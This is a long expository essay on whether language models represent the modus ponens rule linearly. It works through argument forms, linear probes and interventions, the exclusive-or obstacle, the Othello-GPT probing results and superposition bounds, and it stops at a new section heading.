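# Modus ponens and the limits of linear representations in language models

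## Modus ponens, activations and the linear representation hypothesis

Modus ponens is the rule of inference that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Large language models, the neural networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT, follow this rule. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have found that models often represent a property of a text as a direction in the space of their activations, the numbers they compute. These studies mostly cover properties such as the sentiment of a review, the gender of a noun or the location of a city. A rule of inference differs from these properties because it relates several sentences and allows a new one to be inferred from the others.

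Results about sentiment therefore do not show how a model handles modus ponens. The model might represent the rule as a direction, or in a non-linear form that the field's standard tools would not detect. It might also follow the rule without representing it. Current models can apply the rule. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's model Claude (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which function application "is the same as modus ponens", according to IISc's course notes *Propositions as Types*.

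### Four argument forms

In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested 29 models on a set of short inferences. One example starts from the conditional "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding." The clause after "if" is the antecedent, and the clause after "then" is the consequent. A second premise can affirm or deny either clause, which gives four argument forms.

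| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Mary was at the wedding | Sue was at the wedding | Yes |
| Modus tollens | Sue was not at the wedding | Mary was not at the wedding | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | Sue was at the wedding | Mary was at the wedding | No |
| Denying the antecedent | Mary was not at the wedding | Sue was not at the wedding | No |

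An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent are both invalid. Suppose that Sue went and Mary stayed at home. The conditional "if Mary goes, Sue goes" can still be true, since it concerns only the case in which Mary goes. But it would be false to conclude that Mary went because Sue did (affirming the consequent), or that Sue stayed at home because Mary did (denying the antecedent).

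Holliday and colleagues use Alfred Tarski's definition of validity, by which an argument is valid if its conclusion follows however one understands the words in it, apart from logical words such as "if", "not" and "or". The step from "A is to the left of B" to "B is to the right of A" is safe, but it is not logically valid because it depends on the meaning of "left" and "right". To keep models from relying on knowledge of the world, Holliday and colleagues also wrote versions of their questions with invented words, about a flugel that was blimmed and zargled. An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, as when someone affirms the consequent about Mary and Sue going to the wedding and both of them did go. An experiment showing that a model tracks truth therefore does not show that it tracks validity.

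Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, built a test set from the same four forms. They distinguish the forms by whether the second premise concerns the antecedent or the consequent, and whether it affirms or denies it. Validity depends on the exclusive or of these two yes-or-no facts, so neither fact determines it alone, and no weighted sum of the two with a threshold can compute it.

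Holliday and colleagues count modus ponens as uncontroversial when P and Q are plain statements, and as controversial when Q is itself a conditional. For example, three teams remain in a tournament. The Lakers are strong favourites, the Warriors have some chance and the Celtics have almost none. If the Warriors fail to win, then if the Lakers also fail, the Celtics will win. The Warriors will probably fail. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that if the Lakers fail, the Celtics will win, because in that case the Warriors would most likely win. Philosophers disagree about whether modus ponens fails here or the meaning of "if" changes within the argument. Researchers therefore need to define modus ponens and choose a set of test sentences before they can look for it in a language model.

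### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, its residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The token's activation at a given layer is the value of this vector at that layer. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models that Kean and Boix-Adsera studied, has 36 layers, and each activation in its residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as a point or an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Within the layers, attention heads copy information from one token to another, so the activation at the last word of an argument can depend on a conditional two sentences earlier.

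The model predicts the next word from its final activation. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) write λ(x) for the vector of the text x and γ(y) for the vector of each word y in the vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so words with a larger λ(x) · γ(y) are more probable. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

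A linear probe uses the same operation. Researchers collect activations for labelled texts, such as valid and invalid arguments, and fit a weight vector w and a number b so that w · h + b is positive when the activation h belongs to one class and negative when it belongs to the other. This amounts to looking for a flat boundary between the two classes, which are linearly separable if one exists. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can draw a curved boundary.

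A probe reads an activation without changing it, so to find out what the activation does, researchers change it and run the remaining layers. They can add a steering vector v, replacing h by h + αv with α as the strength, and check whether the output shifts in the intended way. They can also copy an activation from a run on one text into a run on another, which is called activation patching, or remove part of the activation, which is called ablation. Kean and Boix-Adsera ablate a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. The rank of the subspace is the number of independent directions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and μ is the average activation over neutral text, their ablation replaces h by μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ). This sets the part of h inside the subspace to its average value and leaves the rest unchanged. If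 the model then fails at logic but can still do arithmetic and answer general-knowledge questions, the subspace mattered for logic in particular.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In early word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if one direction led from male words to female ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea the form that most later work uses. It defines a feature, roughly, as a property of the input that parts of a network respond to, and calls a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ….

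This definition requires only the step from the features to the activation to be linear. Elhage and colleagues think the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input. This matters a lot for logic, because a network could use several non-linear layers to work out whether an argument is valid and then write the result along one direction, and the result would count as a linear representation. The exclusive-or pattern above is an obstacle for a probe that has only the two simpler facts to work with, but not for a network that has already combined them.

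Elhage and colleagues expect linear representations because most of a neural network's computation is linear, so a later layer can easily pick up a feature that has its own direction. They also propose that a model can hold more features than its activations have dimensions, which they call superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, and a model can use them all with slight interference if few features are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo superposition by splitting activations into many directions, with few active at once. Elhage and colleagues think a network could also use non-linear representations by decoding them over several layers, but their intuition is that these are generally inefficient.

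The 2022 formulation does not specify how many features are directions. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguished a weak reading, on which some or many of the features that networks use are directions, from a strong reading, on which all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, since finding many features that are directions does not show that the rest are. Only the strong form would imply much about modus ponens, because if just the weak form is true, a rule of inference may or may not be a direction. The strong form already faces counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

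What it takes for a single feature to be a direction is unclear as well. Veitch, introducing the subject in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and recounted giving up the question of whether it was true in order to find out what it meant. Park and colleagues found three notions in use:

- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie along a common line.
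- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept, for instance whether the next word will be French or English.
- Intervention: adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves others alone, so that an English continuation becomes French without changing its meaning.

Park and colleagues proved that word-pair directions, linear probes and steering vectors are connected. Part of the argument follows directly from the formula for the next word's probability. After a text x, the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")). If every male–female pair of words differs along the same direction, that direction is also a linear probe for whether the next word will be female. The steering direction lies in a different space, that of texts rather than words. To connect the two spaces, Park and colleagues introduced the causal inner product,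 a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. In experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they found directions for a variety of concepts and used the word-pair directions to build both probes and steering vectors.

Validity fits this framework awkwardly. Park and colleagues define a concept as something that one can change in isolation and whose value the output word reveals, as "king" reveals male. Turning the wedding argument from modus ponens into a fallacy requires altering a premise, which also changes who was at the wedding. Ordinary next words don't reveal validity either, unless the prompt asks for a verdict. One can still apply the measurement notion to validity by training a probe on arguments with known labels, and the intervention notion by trying to make a model accept a bad argument. However, the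 theorem's guarantee that the two results will agree does not apply to these experiments.

The proof also concerns only the last layer, where the formula for the next word applies. Yet *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a mathematical study, describes the hypothesis as a "remarkably useful" principle about intermediate layers. The same name therefore refers to different parts of the network in theory and in practice.

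### Which features researchers have tested

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 papers using the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Their table of experimental evidence lists linear representations of the positions of pieces in the board game Othello, the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political leaning, refusal, truthfulness, plural forms, the relation of a country to its capital, and the relation of a kind to a broader kind, such as dog to animal. It also includes directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for code that implements addition. A shorter part of the table covers curved arrangements, including the circle of weekdays. Researchers found no representation of the expected kind for some relations, including rare pairings such as a company and its chief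 executive and, in one study, the relation of a part to its whole.

The table contains no rule of inference. Truthfulness is similar, but a true sentence is not a valid argument. The relation between a category and a broader one is closer, since it justifies the step from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal". But it relates two concepts, while modus ponens is a pattern across three statements that can be about anything.

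This gap shows what researchers have examined, but it is hardly evidence about what models contain, because an untested feature could turn out to be linearly represented or not. It also doesn't show that nobody has tested logic. Lee and colleagues deliberately included only work that presents itself as a contribution on the linear representation hypothesis, and they name an influential 2019 study of grammar that they left out for this reason. Kean and Boix-Adsera's study is also missing from the table, although they applied linear probes to the four argument forms. Their probes could detect validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of Qwen3-8B and layer 24 of Gemma-4-12B.

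The absence undercuts the common inference that modus ponens must also be a direction because the table contains many successes. Lee and colleagues stress that linear evidence for one feature does not carry over to another. The table supports this, since the relation between country and capital behaves differently from the relation between company and chief executive in the same models. A large share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools. When such a tool finds nothing in a study of logic, that result does not test the assumption, and a non-linear encoding remains possible.

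### Naming the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset

Lee and colleagues criticize the weak form of the hypothesis as unfalsifiable. If someone finds a feature with a curved representation, a defender can reply that it is not one of the "some" features the hypothesis covers. They propose replacing the general claim with many specific ones, each of which names a model M, a location l in it, a feature f and a dataset D. Researchers must also state how they will measure error and the maximum error ε they will tolerate. The feature is linearly represented at l if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which W·h + b predicts f with an average error of at most ε over the activations h of the texts in D.

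All four items can change the verdict. The choice of feature gives the clearest example. A small model trained on Othello games has to track which squares hold which pieces. Linear probes for "black" or "white" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy on its activations, which could have passed for evidence of a non-linear encoding. Probes for "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99 per cent. The model had encoded the board linearly, but in terms that the researchers had not thought of at first. The dataset also matters, since one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. Results vary by layer too. Sentiment is easiest to read in the middle of the network and harder towards the end, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

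Kean and Boix-Adsera's result applies to the feature "this argument is valid" in Qwen3-8B, at layer 21, on short arguments that they generated from 14 families of templates. It does not yet extend to arguments in newspaper articles, inferences with several steps, or modus ponens as distinct from modus tollens. A later experiment with a different model or other sentences could find no such boundary without contradicting this result.

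Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, a distinction that applies to every probe. A probe may be able to extract a feature from an activation even if later layers don't rely on that feature to produce the output. To establish use, a researcher has to change the activation in a way that corresponds to a different value of the feature and check that the output changes to match. For example, if a probe reads "valid" from the activation at the end of the wedding argument, the model may still have reached the conclusion about Sue by another route, with the readable trace of validity as a by-product. An intervention that shows the model uses the trace shows this only for the task in the experiment. A model that uses the trace when a prompt asks whether an argument is valid may ignore it when continuing a story.

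### What "represents modus ponens" can mean

The claim that a model represents modus ponens can mean four different things, and each requires its own evidence. For example, a model might process the conditional about Mary and Sue, then the statement that Mary was at the wedding.

The model may detect that the text contains the pattern, in which case its activations differ systematically between modus ponens and everything else, including modus tollens. Such a feature could be quite shallow. A detector that checks whether the second premise repeats the words after "if" without adding "not" would correctly identify the wedding argument, but it would not represent whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

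A language model may have a feature that represents whether an argument is valid. This feature would group modus ponens with modus tollens and separate them from the two fallacies, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. Most experiments on logic inside language models look for this feature because validity is easy to label. Finding it would not show whether the model treats modus ponens and modus tollens as different rules.

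A model may carry out the inference, concluding from the two premises that Sue is present, whether it writes the conclusion down or only relies on it later. To do this, it needs a mechanism that matches the second premise to the antecedent of the conditional and retrieves the consequent. It does not need an activation that labels the argument as valid or as modus ponens, just as most people draw the conclusion without thinking of the rule.

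Finally, the model may have a general concept of the rule. It would then use the same internal element for the wedding argument, the same argument about flugels, a version with "whenever" in place of "if", a line of a Lean proof, and a textbook paragraph that discusses modus ponens by name. An experimenter would have to find that element in all these settings and show that the model uses it in each. This is the most demanding of the four claims and the closest to what a teacher means by saying that a student understands the rule.

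The question of whether a representation is linear is clear for a pattern detector, a validity feature or a general concept, but less clear for the inference itself. Smith, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes explicit representation, in which some part of a system stands for a rule, from tacit representation, in which the system is merely disposed to act as the rule requires. A network that plays chess may well represent the board explicitly, but it need not explicitly represent the rule that knights move in an L-shape, because a collection of circuits, small groups of components that do a job together, can produce knight moves without such a representation. Not every rule can be explicit, since a system that looked up a rule for every step would need another rule for each lookup, and so on without end.

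Lewis Carroll made a similar point about modus ponens in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but asks why it must accept Q. Achilles writes the rule down as a further premise, and the tortoise accepts that too, then asks the same question again. However many premises Achilles adds, someone still has to draw the conclusion. In a language model, the layers do this. An activation might represent "Mary was there", and a later one "Sue was there", both as directions that a linear probe can read, with the rule appearing only in how the network computes the second from the first.

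## Which logical properties a linear probe can read

"Modus ponens is a non-linear concept" can mean two things. It may mean that the concept is a non-linear function of some given features, so no threshold on a weighted sum of them can compute it. Or it may mean that a model encodes the concept non-linearly, so no linear probe at the layer in question can read it. Neither implies the other, since a network can store the result of a non-linear computation along one direction, and it can also encode a linear function of the features non-linearly.

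### Four arguments at the corners of a square

The four argument forms about Mary and Sue illustrate what a linear probe can do with two simple features. Let a be +1 if the second premise concerns the antecedent and −1 if it concerns the consequent. Let s be +1 if that premise affirms its clause and −1 if it denies it. The four forms are then the corners of a square in the (a, s) plane.

| Form | a | s | a × s | Valid? |
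|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Modus tollens | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | −1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Denying the antecedent | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |

A linear probe on these two numbers computes w₁a + w₂s + b and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. With both weights set to 1 and b set to −1, the result is 1 for modus ponens, −1 for each of the two fallacies and −3 for modus tollens, so the probe outputs "yes" only for modus ponens. Other weights can pick out any one of the other three forms in the same way.

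No choice of weights lets the probe detect validity. The probe would have to give a positive result for both valid forms, so w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b would both be positive. Their sum is 2b, so b would be positive. The probe would also have to give a negative result for both fallacies. Those two results also sum to 2b, so b would have to be negative as well, which is impossible. Geometrically, the valid forms lie on one diagonal of the square and the fallacies on the other, and because the diagonals cross, no straight line can separate the two groups.

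A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly. The modus ponens detector above achieves this, since its only mistake as a test of validity is to reject modus tollens. In an experiment with equal numbers of the four forms, 75 per cent accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has worked out which arguments are valid. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, would do worse on these exact points, because its best fit gives both codes a weight of zero and the probe performs at chance.

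Adding the product a × s as a third coordinate makes the valid and invalid forms linearly separable. The valid forms lie at height +1 and the invalid ones at height −1, so the plane at height zero divides them. The four points are now the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any group of its corners from the rest.

Of the 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four combinations of two binary features, 14 are linearly separable, including "and" and "or". With features coded as 0 or 1, University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* computes "and" by adding the two features and subtracting 1.5, which leaves a positive number only if both are 1. Subtracting 0.5 instead gives "or". The two exceptions are exclusive or and its negation, and validity here amounts to one of these.

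"If–then" is also easy for a linear probe to read, at least as elementary logic defines it. The material conditional "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If true is 1 and false is 0, Q − P + 0.5 is negative in that case and positive in the other three. A probe with access to the truth of P and Q could therefore read the truth of the conditional.

Applying modus ponens also requires only an "and". A model should infer Q when the text gives both "if P then Q" and P, and a single threshold can check for both. The model must also check that the P in the premise matches the P in the conditional, which attention heads can do. So the only non-linear function among these properties is the one that separates modus ponens and modus tollens from the two fallacies.

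Separable functions become rare as the number of features grows. With three yes-or-no features, 104 of the 256 possible functions are separable. With four, 1,882 of 65,536 are, or less than 3 per cent. The functions that interest logicians are not a random sample, but a probe for the validity of longer arguments will often work only if the model has already combined some of the features.

### How one layer computes a product

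Each layer of a transformer contains, besides its attention heads, a small network known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A neuron in it takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a non-linear function to the result. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Two ReLU neurons are enough to multiply the codes above:

a × s = ReLU(a + s) + ReLU(−a − s) − 1

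For modus ponens, a + s is 2, so the first term is 2, the second is 0 and the total is 1. For modus tollens, the first term is 0, the second is 2 and the total is again 1. For both fallacies, a + s is 0, so neither neuron is active and the total is −1. The first neuron in effect detects modus ponens, and the second detects modus tollens.

The layer then multiplies this total by some vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. A linear probe that fails on the activation before this layer can succeed on the activation after it by reading along w. Validity is still the same non-linear function of a and s, but from this layer on the model encodes it linearly. This is one way a model such as Qwen3-8B could develop a direction for validity in its middle layers.

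A model needs to combine many pairs of features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, so using one or two neurons for each pair would take thousands of neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) showed how a layer can compute the "and" of every pair with far fewer. In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A linear readout checks whether two particular features are both present by averaging the neurons connected to both. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the averaging keeps the error small if few features are present at a time. Exclusive or then takes little extra computation, because it equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ and x₂).

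Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the same task and found a different arrangement. The network had 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. The table gives each group's output with a constant of 0.05 added inside the ReLU, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

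| Inputs | Weights + + | Weights + − | Weights − + | Weights − − | "And" | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are weighted sums of the four before them. The "and" column is 4 times the difference between the sum of the groups with matching signs and the sum of the groups with mixed signs. The exclusive or column is 20/3 times the sum of the mixed groups, minus 40/3 times the group with two negative weights. Because the four groups respond differently enough, a suitable weighted sum can produce any of the 16 functions of two inputs. Newgas had trained the network only on "and", but the same neurons also made exclusive or readable.

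### Exclusive-or features in trained models

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested the claim that whenever a large language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their exclusive or, even if the model has no use for it. For example, a model that represented "this text is positive" and "this text is about football" would also have a direction for texts with exactly one of these properties. Marks found the claim absurd and ran experiments to refute it.

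Marks ran LLaMA-2-13B on short statements about cities, such as "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand." Half the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", some contained the word "not", and some were false. Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 activation at the full stop. The probes could read whether the speaker was Alice or the statement contained "not", but not both. It is hard to see why a model would compute this. The probes were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate for every pair of features that Marks tried, including in a test on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

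This creates two problems for interpretability. First, if exclusive ors can themselves be combined, N basic features give rise to about 2ᴺ directions. Second, probes should fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth using only Alice's statements. On those statements, "true" gives the same labels as "either the statement is true or the speaker is Bob, but not both", while on Bob's statements the two give opposite labels. If both directions were equally prominent in the activations, the probe would learn an equal mixture of them and do no better than chance on Bob's statements.

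Marks's truth probe, trained on Alice's statements, also worked well on Bob's, though probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. To reconcile these findings, Marks favored the explanation that activations vary much more along the directions of basic features than along those of their exclusive ors. In the city data, "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third greatest, while their exclusive or only began to show from about the sixth.

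It remained unclear why models would have these directions. Marks first considered whether they arose by accident, since a network that applies many non-linear functions to its input might make almost anything readable. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, but for the exclusive or they did no better than the 75 per cent accuracy that a line can reach on the four corners of a square. Marks then leaned towards the view that many useful features each correlate slightly with the exclusive or, and that a probe can add up these weak signals.

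Researchers who commented on the experiments proposed other explanations. One ran small random networks and found that exclusive ors became readable by accident only when the input contained many copies of each feature, as it often does in transformers. Another argued that features interfere with one another during computation. If some attention heads help to compute both A and B, the vector for A will differ slightly when B is also present, and a probe can use the difference. A third suggested that combining other features with "not" is useful for understanding sentences, so at least some of the exclusive ors might have a purpose.

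The interference proposal is easy to state for the four argument forms. Any four activations can be written as

h = μ + a·u + s·v + (a × s)·w

where μ is their average and u, v and w are vectors. If the model treats the two codes independently, w is zero and the four activations form a flat parallelogram, on which no linear probe can read validity. If w is not zero and points out of the plane of u and v, a probe can read validity perfectly, however short w is, so long as the activations have no other variation. A tiny departure from independence is enough. Real activations also vary with names, topics and wording, so in practice w must be long enough to stand out from this variation.

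Other comments questioned the evidence. One commenter, who tried a similar experiment on a different model with product reviews, read each basic feature with more than 90 per cent accuracy but the exclusive or with at most 75 per cent. Others noticed that some of Marks's probes had scored well below 50 per cent, which should not happen with properly random data. Marks traced this to how small datasets had been split between training and testing, and the anomaly disappeared when Marks repeated the experiment on 10,000 new inputs. The exclusive-or directions look real, but a handful of tests is not enough to show that models have them for all pairs of features.

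Hänni and colleagues later proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the "and" of every pair of features linearly readable, provided that few features are present at a time. They suggested that this might explain why arbitrary exclusive ors are readable, even if the model doesn't use them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, extends the point to many other functions of the input. Marks's shuffled network is evidence against applying this directly to LLaMA-2-13B, because random weights were not enough there, though the theorem describes a single idealised layer and the experiment tested a whole transformer.

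Newgas explains why probes can still generalize. In the table above, reading an exclusive or needs weights as large as 13.3, while reading one input alone needs weights no larger than 4. Researchers normally train probes with a penalty on large weights, so when a basic feature and an exclusive or fit the training data equally well, the probe tends to learn the basic feature. This tendency can reverse under some settings with one type of penalty.

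Given these results, a probe for validity may succeed only because the model represents two simpler properties, "concerns the antecedent" and "affirms", and makes their product readable as a side effect. Validity is the exclusive or of these properties, so no shallow cue such as the word "not" can separate valid from invalid arguments by itself, but this does not rule out the side effect. A useful control would be to train a probe on an exclusive or of two irrelevant properties of the same arguments, such as whether the name in the conclusion is a woman's and whether the text mentions a wedding. If that probe did equally well, the accuracy for validity would not be evidence that the model represents validity specifically. Interventions, which Kean and Boix-Adsera also carried out, test whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds.

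Linear separability also does not guarantee that a model can combine a feature with others. Hänni and colleagues distinguish features that some flat boundary separates, however small the gap, from features whose value a weighted sum reproduces within a small error on every input. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ can take any value from 0 to 1, and that feature A is "x₁ is above 0.5" and feature B is "x₂ is above 0.5". A threshold on x₁ reads A and a threshold on x₂ reads B, but no line can separate the points with both features from the rest, because (1, 0.49) and (0.49, 1) each lack one feature while the point halfway between them has both. Hänni and colleagues proved that for some separable features even a further MLP layer cannot make their "and" separable, whereas features that a weighted sum reproduces within a small error are easy to combine. A probe that reads "the premise affirms" with a tiny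 margin therefore may not have found a feature that the model can use in further computation.

### Othello and the choice of features

Othello-GPT, the Othello model mentioned earlier, is the standard example of an encoding that looked non-linear because researchers were probing for the wrong feature. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

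In Othello, the board is hard to work out from a list of moves because one move can flip discs far away. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time in every layer, hardly better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer. They then edited the activations until the non-linear probe decoded a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly and used this representation.

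*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model for "mine" and "yours" instead. The best results from the two studies were as follows.

| Study | Probe | Labels for each square | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
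| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The explanation is again the exclusive-or square. Let r be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when r × t is +1 and white when it is −1. So if the model stores r and t along separate directions, a linear probe for the disc's colour must fail, because the direction that indicates black on one move indicates white on the next. A linear probe that Nanda trained only on positions with the same player to move was almost perfect. Nanda suspected that the earlier non-linear probe had read r and t and multiplied them.

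"Mine" and "yours" make sense for a model that has to produce moves for both players, because the rules stay the same when the colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model used these directions. They flipped a disc by adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 2.72 errors without any intervention, 0.12 with the earlier method of editing through a non-linear probe, and 0.10 with the added vector. For erasing a disc, adding the vector for "empty" left 0.02 errors, against 0.11 for the non-linear method.

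Later work on larger models has superseded these figures. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled positions.

Logical properties can also be labeled in more than one way. The argument "If Mary was not at the wedding, then Sue was there. Mary was not at the wedding. So Sue was there" is modus ponens, although its second premise contains "not". The second premise affirms the conditional's antecedent when both contain "not" or neither does. If the model stores whether the two match, a probe for whether the premise contains "not" may have to compute an exclusive or when the conditionals vary, and the reverse is also possible. A poor result from a linear probe for one label is therefore a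 reason to try the others before concluding that the encoding is non-linear.

In the first table, each of the columns a, s and a × s is the product of the other two. If a model stored a and a × s along separate directions, but not s, a linear probe could read validity but not whether the premise affirms its clause. Whether a probe can read s depends on what the model has stored, even though logicians regard s as the simpler property.

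### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

A linear probe may be unable to recover a feature even if the feature has its own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation is a sum of feature directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' definition. Linear accessibility means each feature has a probe vector whose product with the activation recovers the feature's strength, up to a small error.

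A model can represent a feature linearly even though no linear probe can detect it. Suppose an activation is a single number, and features A, B and C add 1, 2 and 3 to it, with at most one of them present at a time. This representation is linear, and the number identifies the feature exactly. But no threshold can detect B, because 2 lies between 1 and 3. A non-linear probe can detect B by checking whether the number is close to 2. B's encoding at that layer is therefore non-linear in the sense that no linear probe can detect it, although the model stored it by addition.

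In larger spaces, the obstacle is interference. When a probe measures one feature, every other feature present adds a little to the result, in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the probe vector. The feature directions need not be perpendicular to each other. "Cat" and "happy" may point in similar directions, but a probe for "cat" can still avoid interference from "happy" if the probe vector is perpendicular to the "happy" direction.

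The mathematical results concern the number of dimensions d that a model needs to store m features when at most k are present in any one text. If the decoding can be non-linear, d only has to grow in proportion to k log(m/k), a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements. If the decoding has to be linear, k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant, and the model needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for non-linear decoding and almost quadruples the number needed for linear decoding. In both cases the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with d, so superposition is compatible with linear probes. The lower bound for linear decoding also holds if the probe only has to give a yes-or-no answer, and adding a bias and a non-linear activation function at its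 output makes little difference.

The required dimension d grows with the square of k, the number of features present, because the total error must stay below ε even if the interference from all k features adds up with the same sign. Each feature must therefore contribute less than ε/k. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about (k/ε)². There is a further factor of log m because the overlaps must be small enough for all m features at once.

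Interference usually partly cancels, because some contributions are positive and some are negative. The total then grows like √k, and the number of dimensions required falls to about k log m. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves this for random directions and any fixed set of features present, with explicit constants. Without noise, the bound is d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ), where δ is the probability of failure. For a million features, 20 of them present at full strength, an error below 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, the bound is about 3,060 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in Qwen3-8B's activations.

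So linear probes should usually work, but the guarantee does not cover every combination of features. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. A model can give them similar directions, and the resulting interference helps when they do occur together but hurts in a text about Christmas in July. Logic depends on unusual combinations because modus ponens applies to any P and Q, including ones that have never appeared together. Interference could therefore make a probe that reads validity in ordinary sentences fail on strange ones, even though the model stores validity along the same direction in both.

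A model might still recover the feature in such cases, because it has more than one layer. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding, which repeatedly estimates which features are present and subtracts their contribution. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder makes only a single pass, so it faces roughly the same limits as a linear probe. A language model could in principle pack its features more densely than either tool can decode.

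## Directions and subspaces for logical validity

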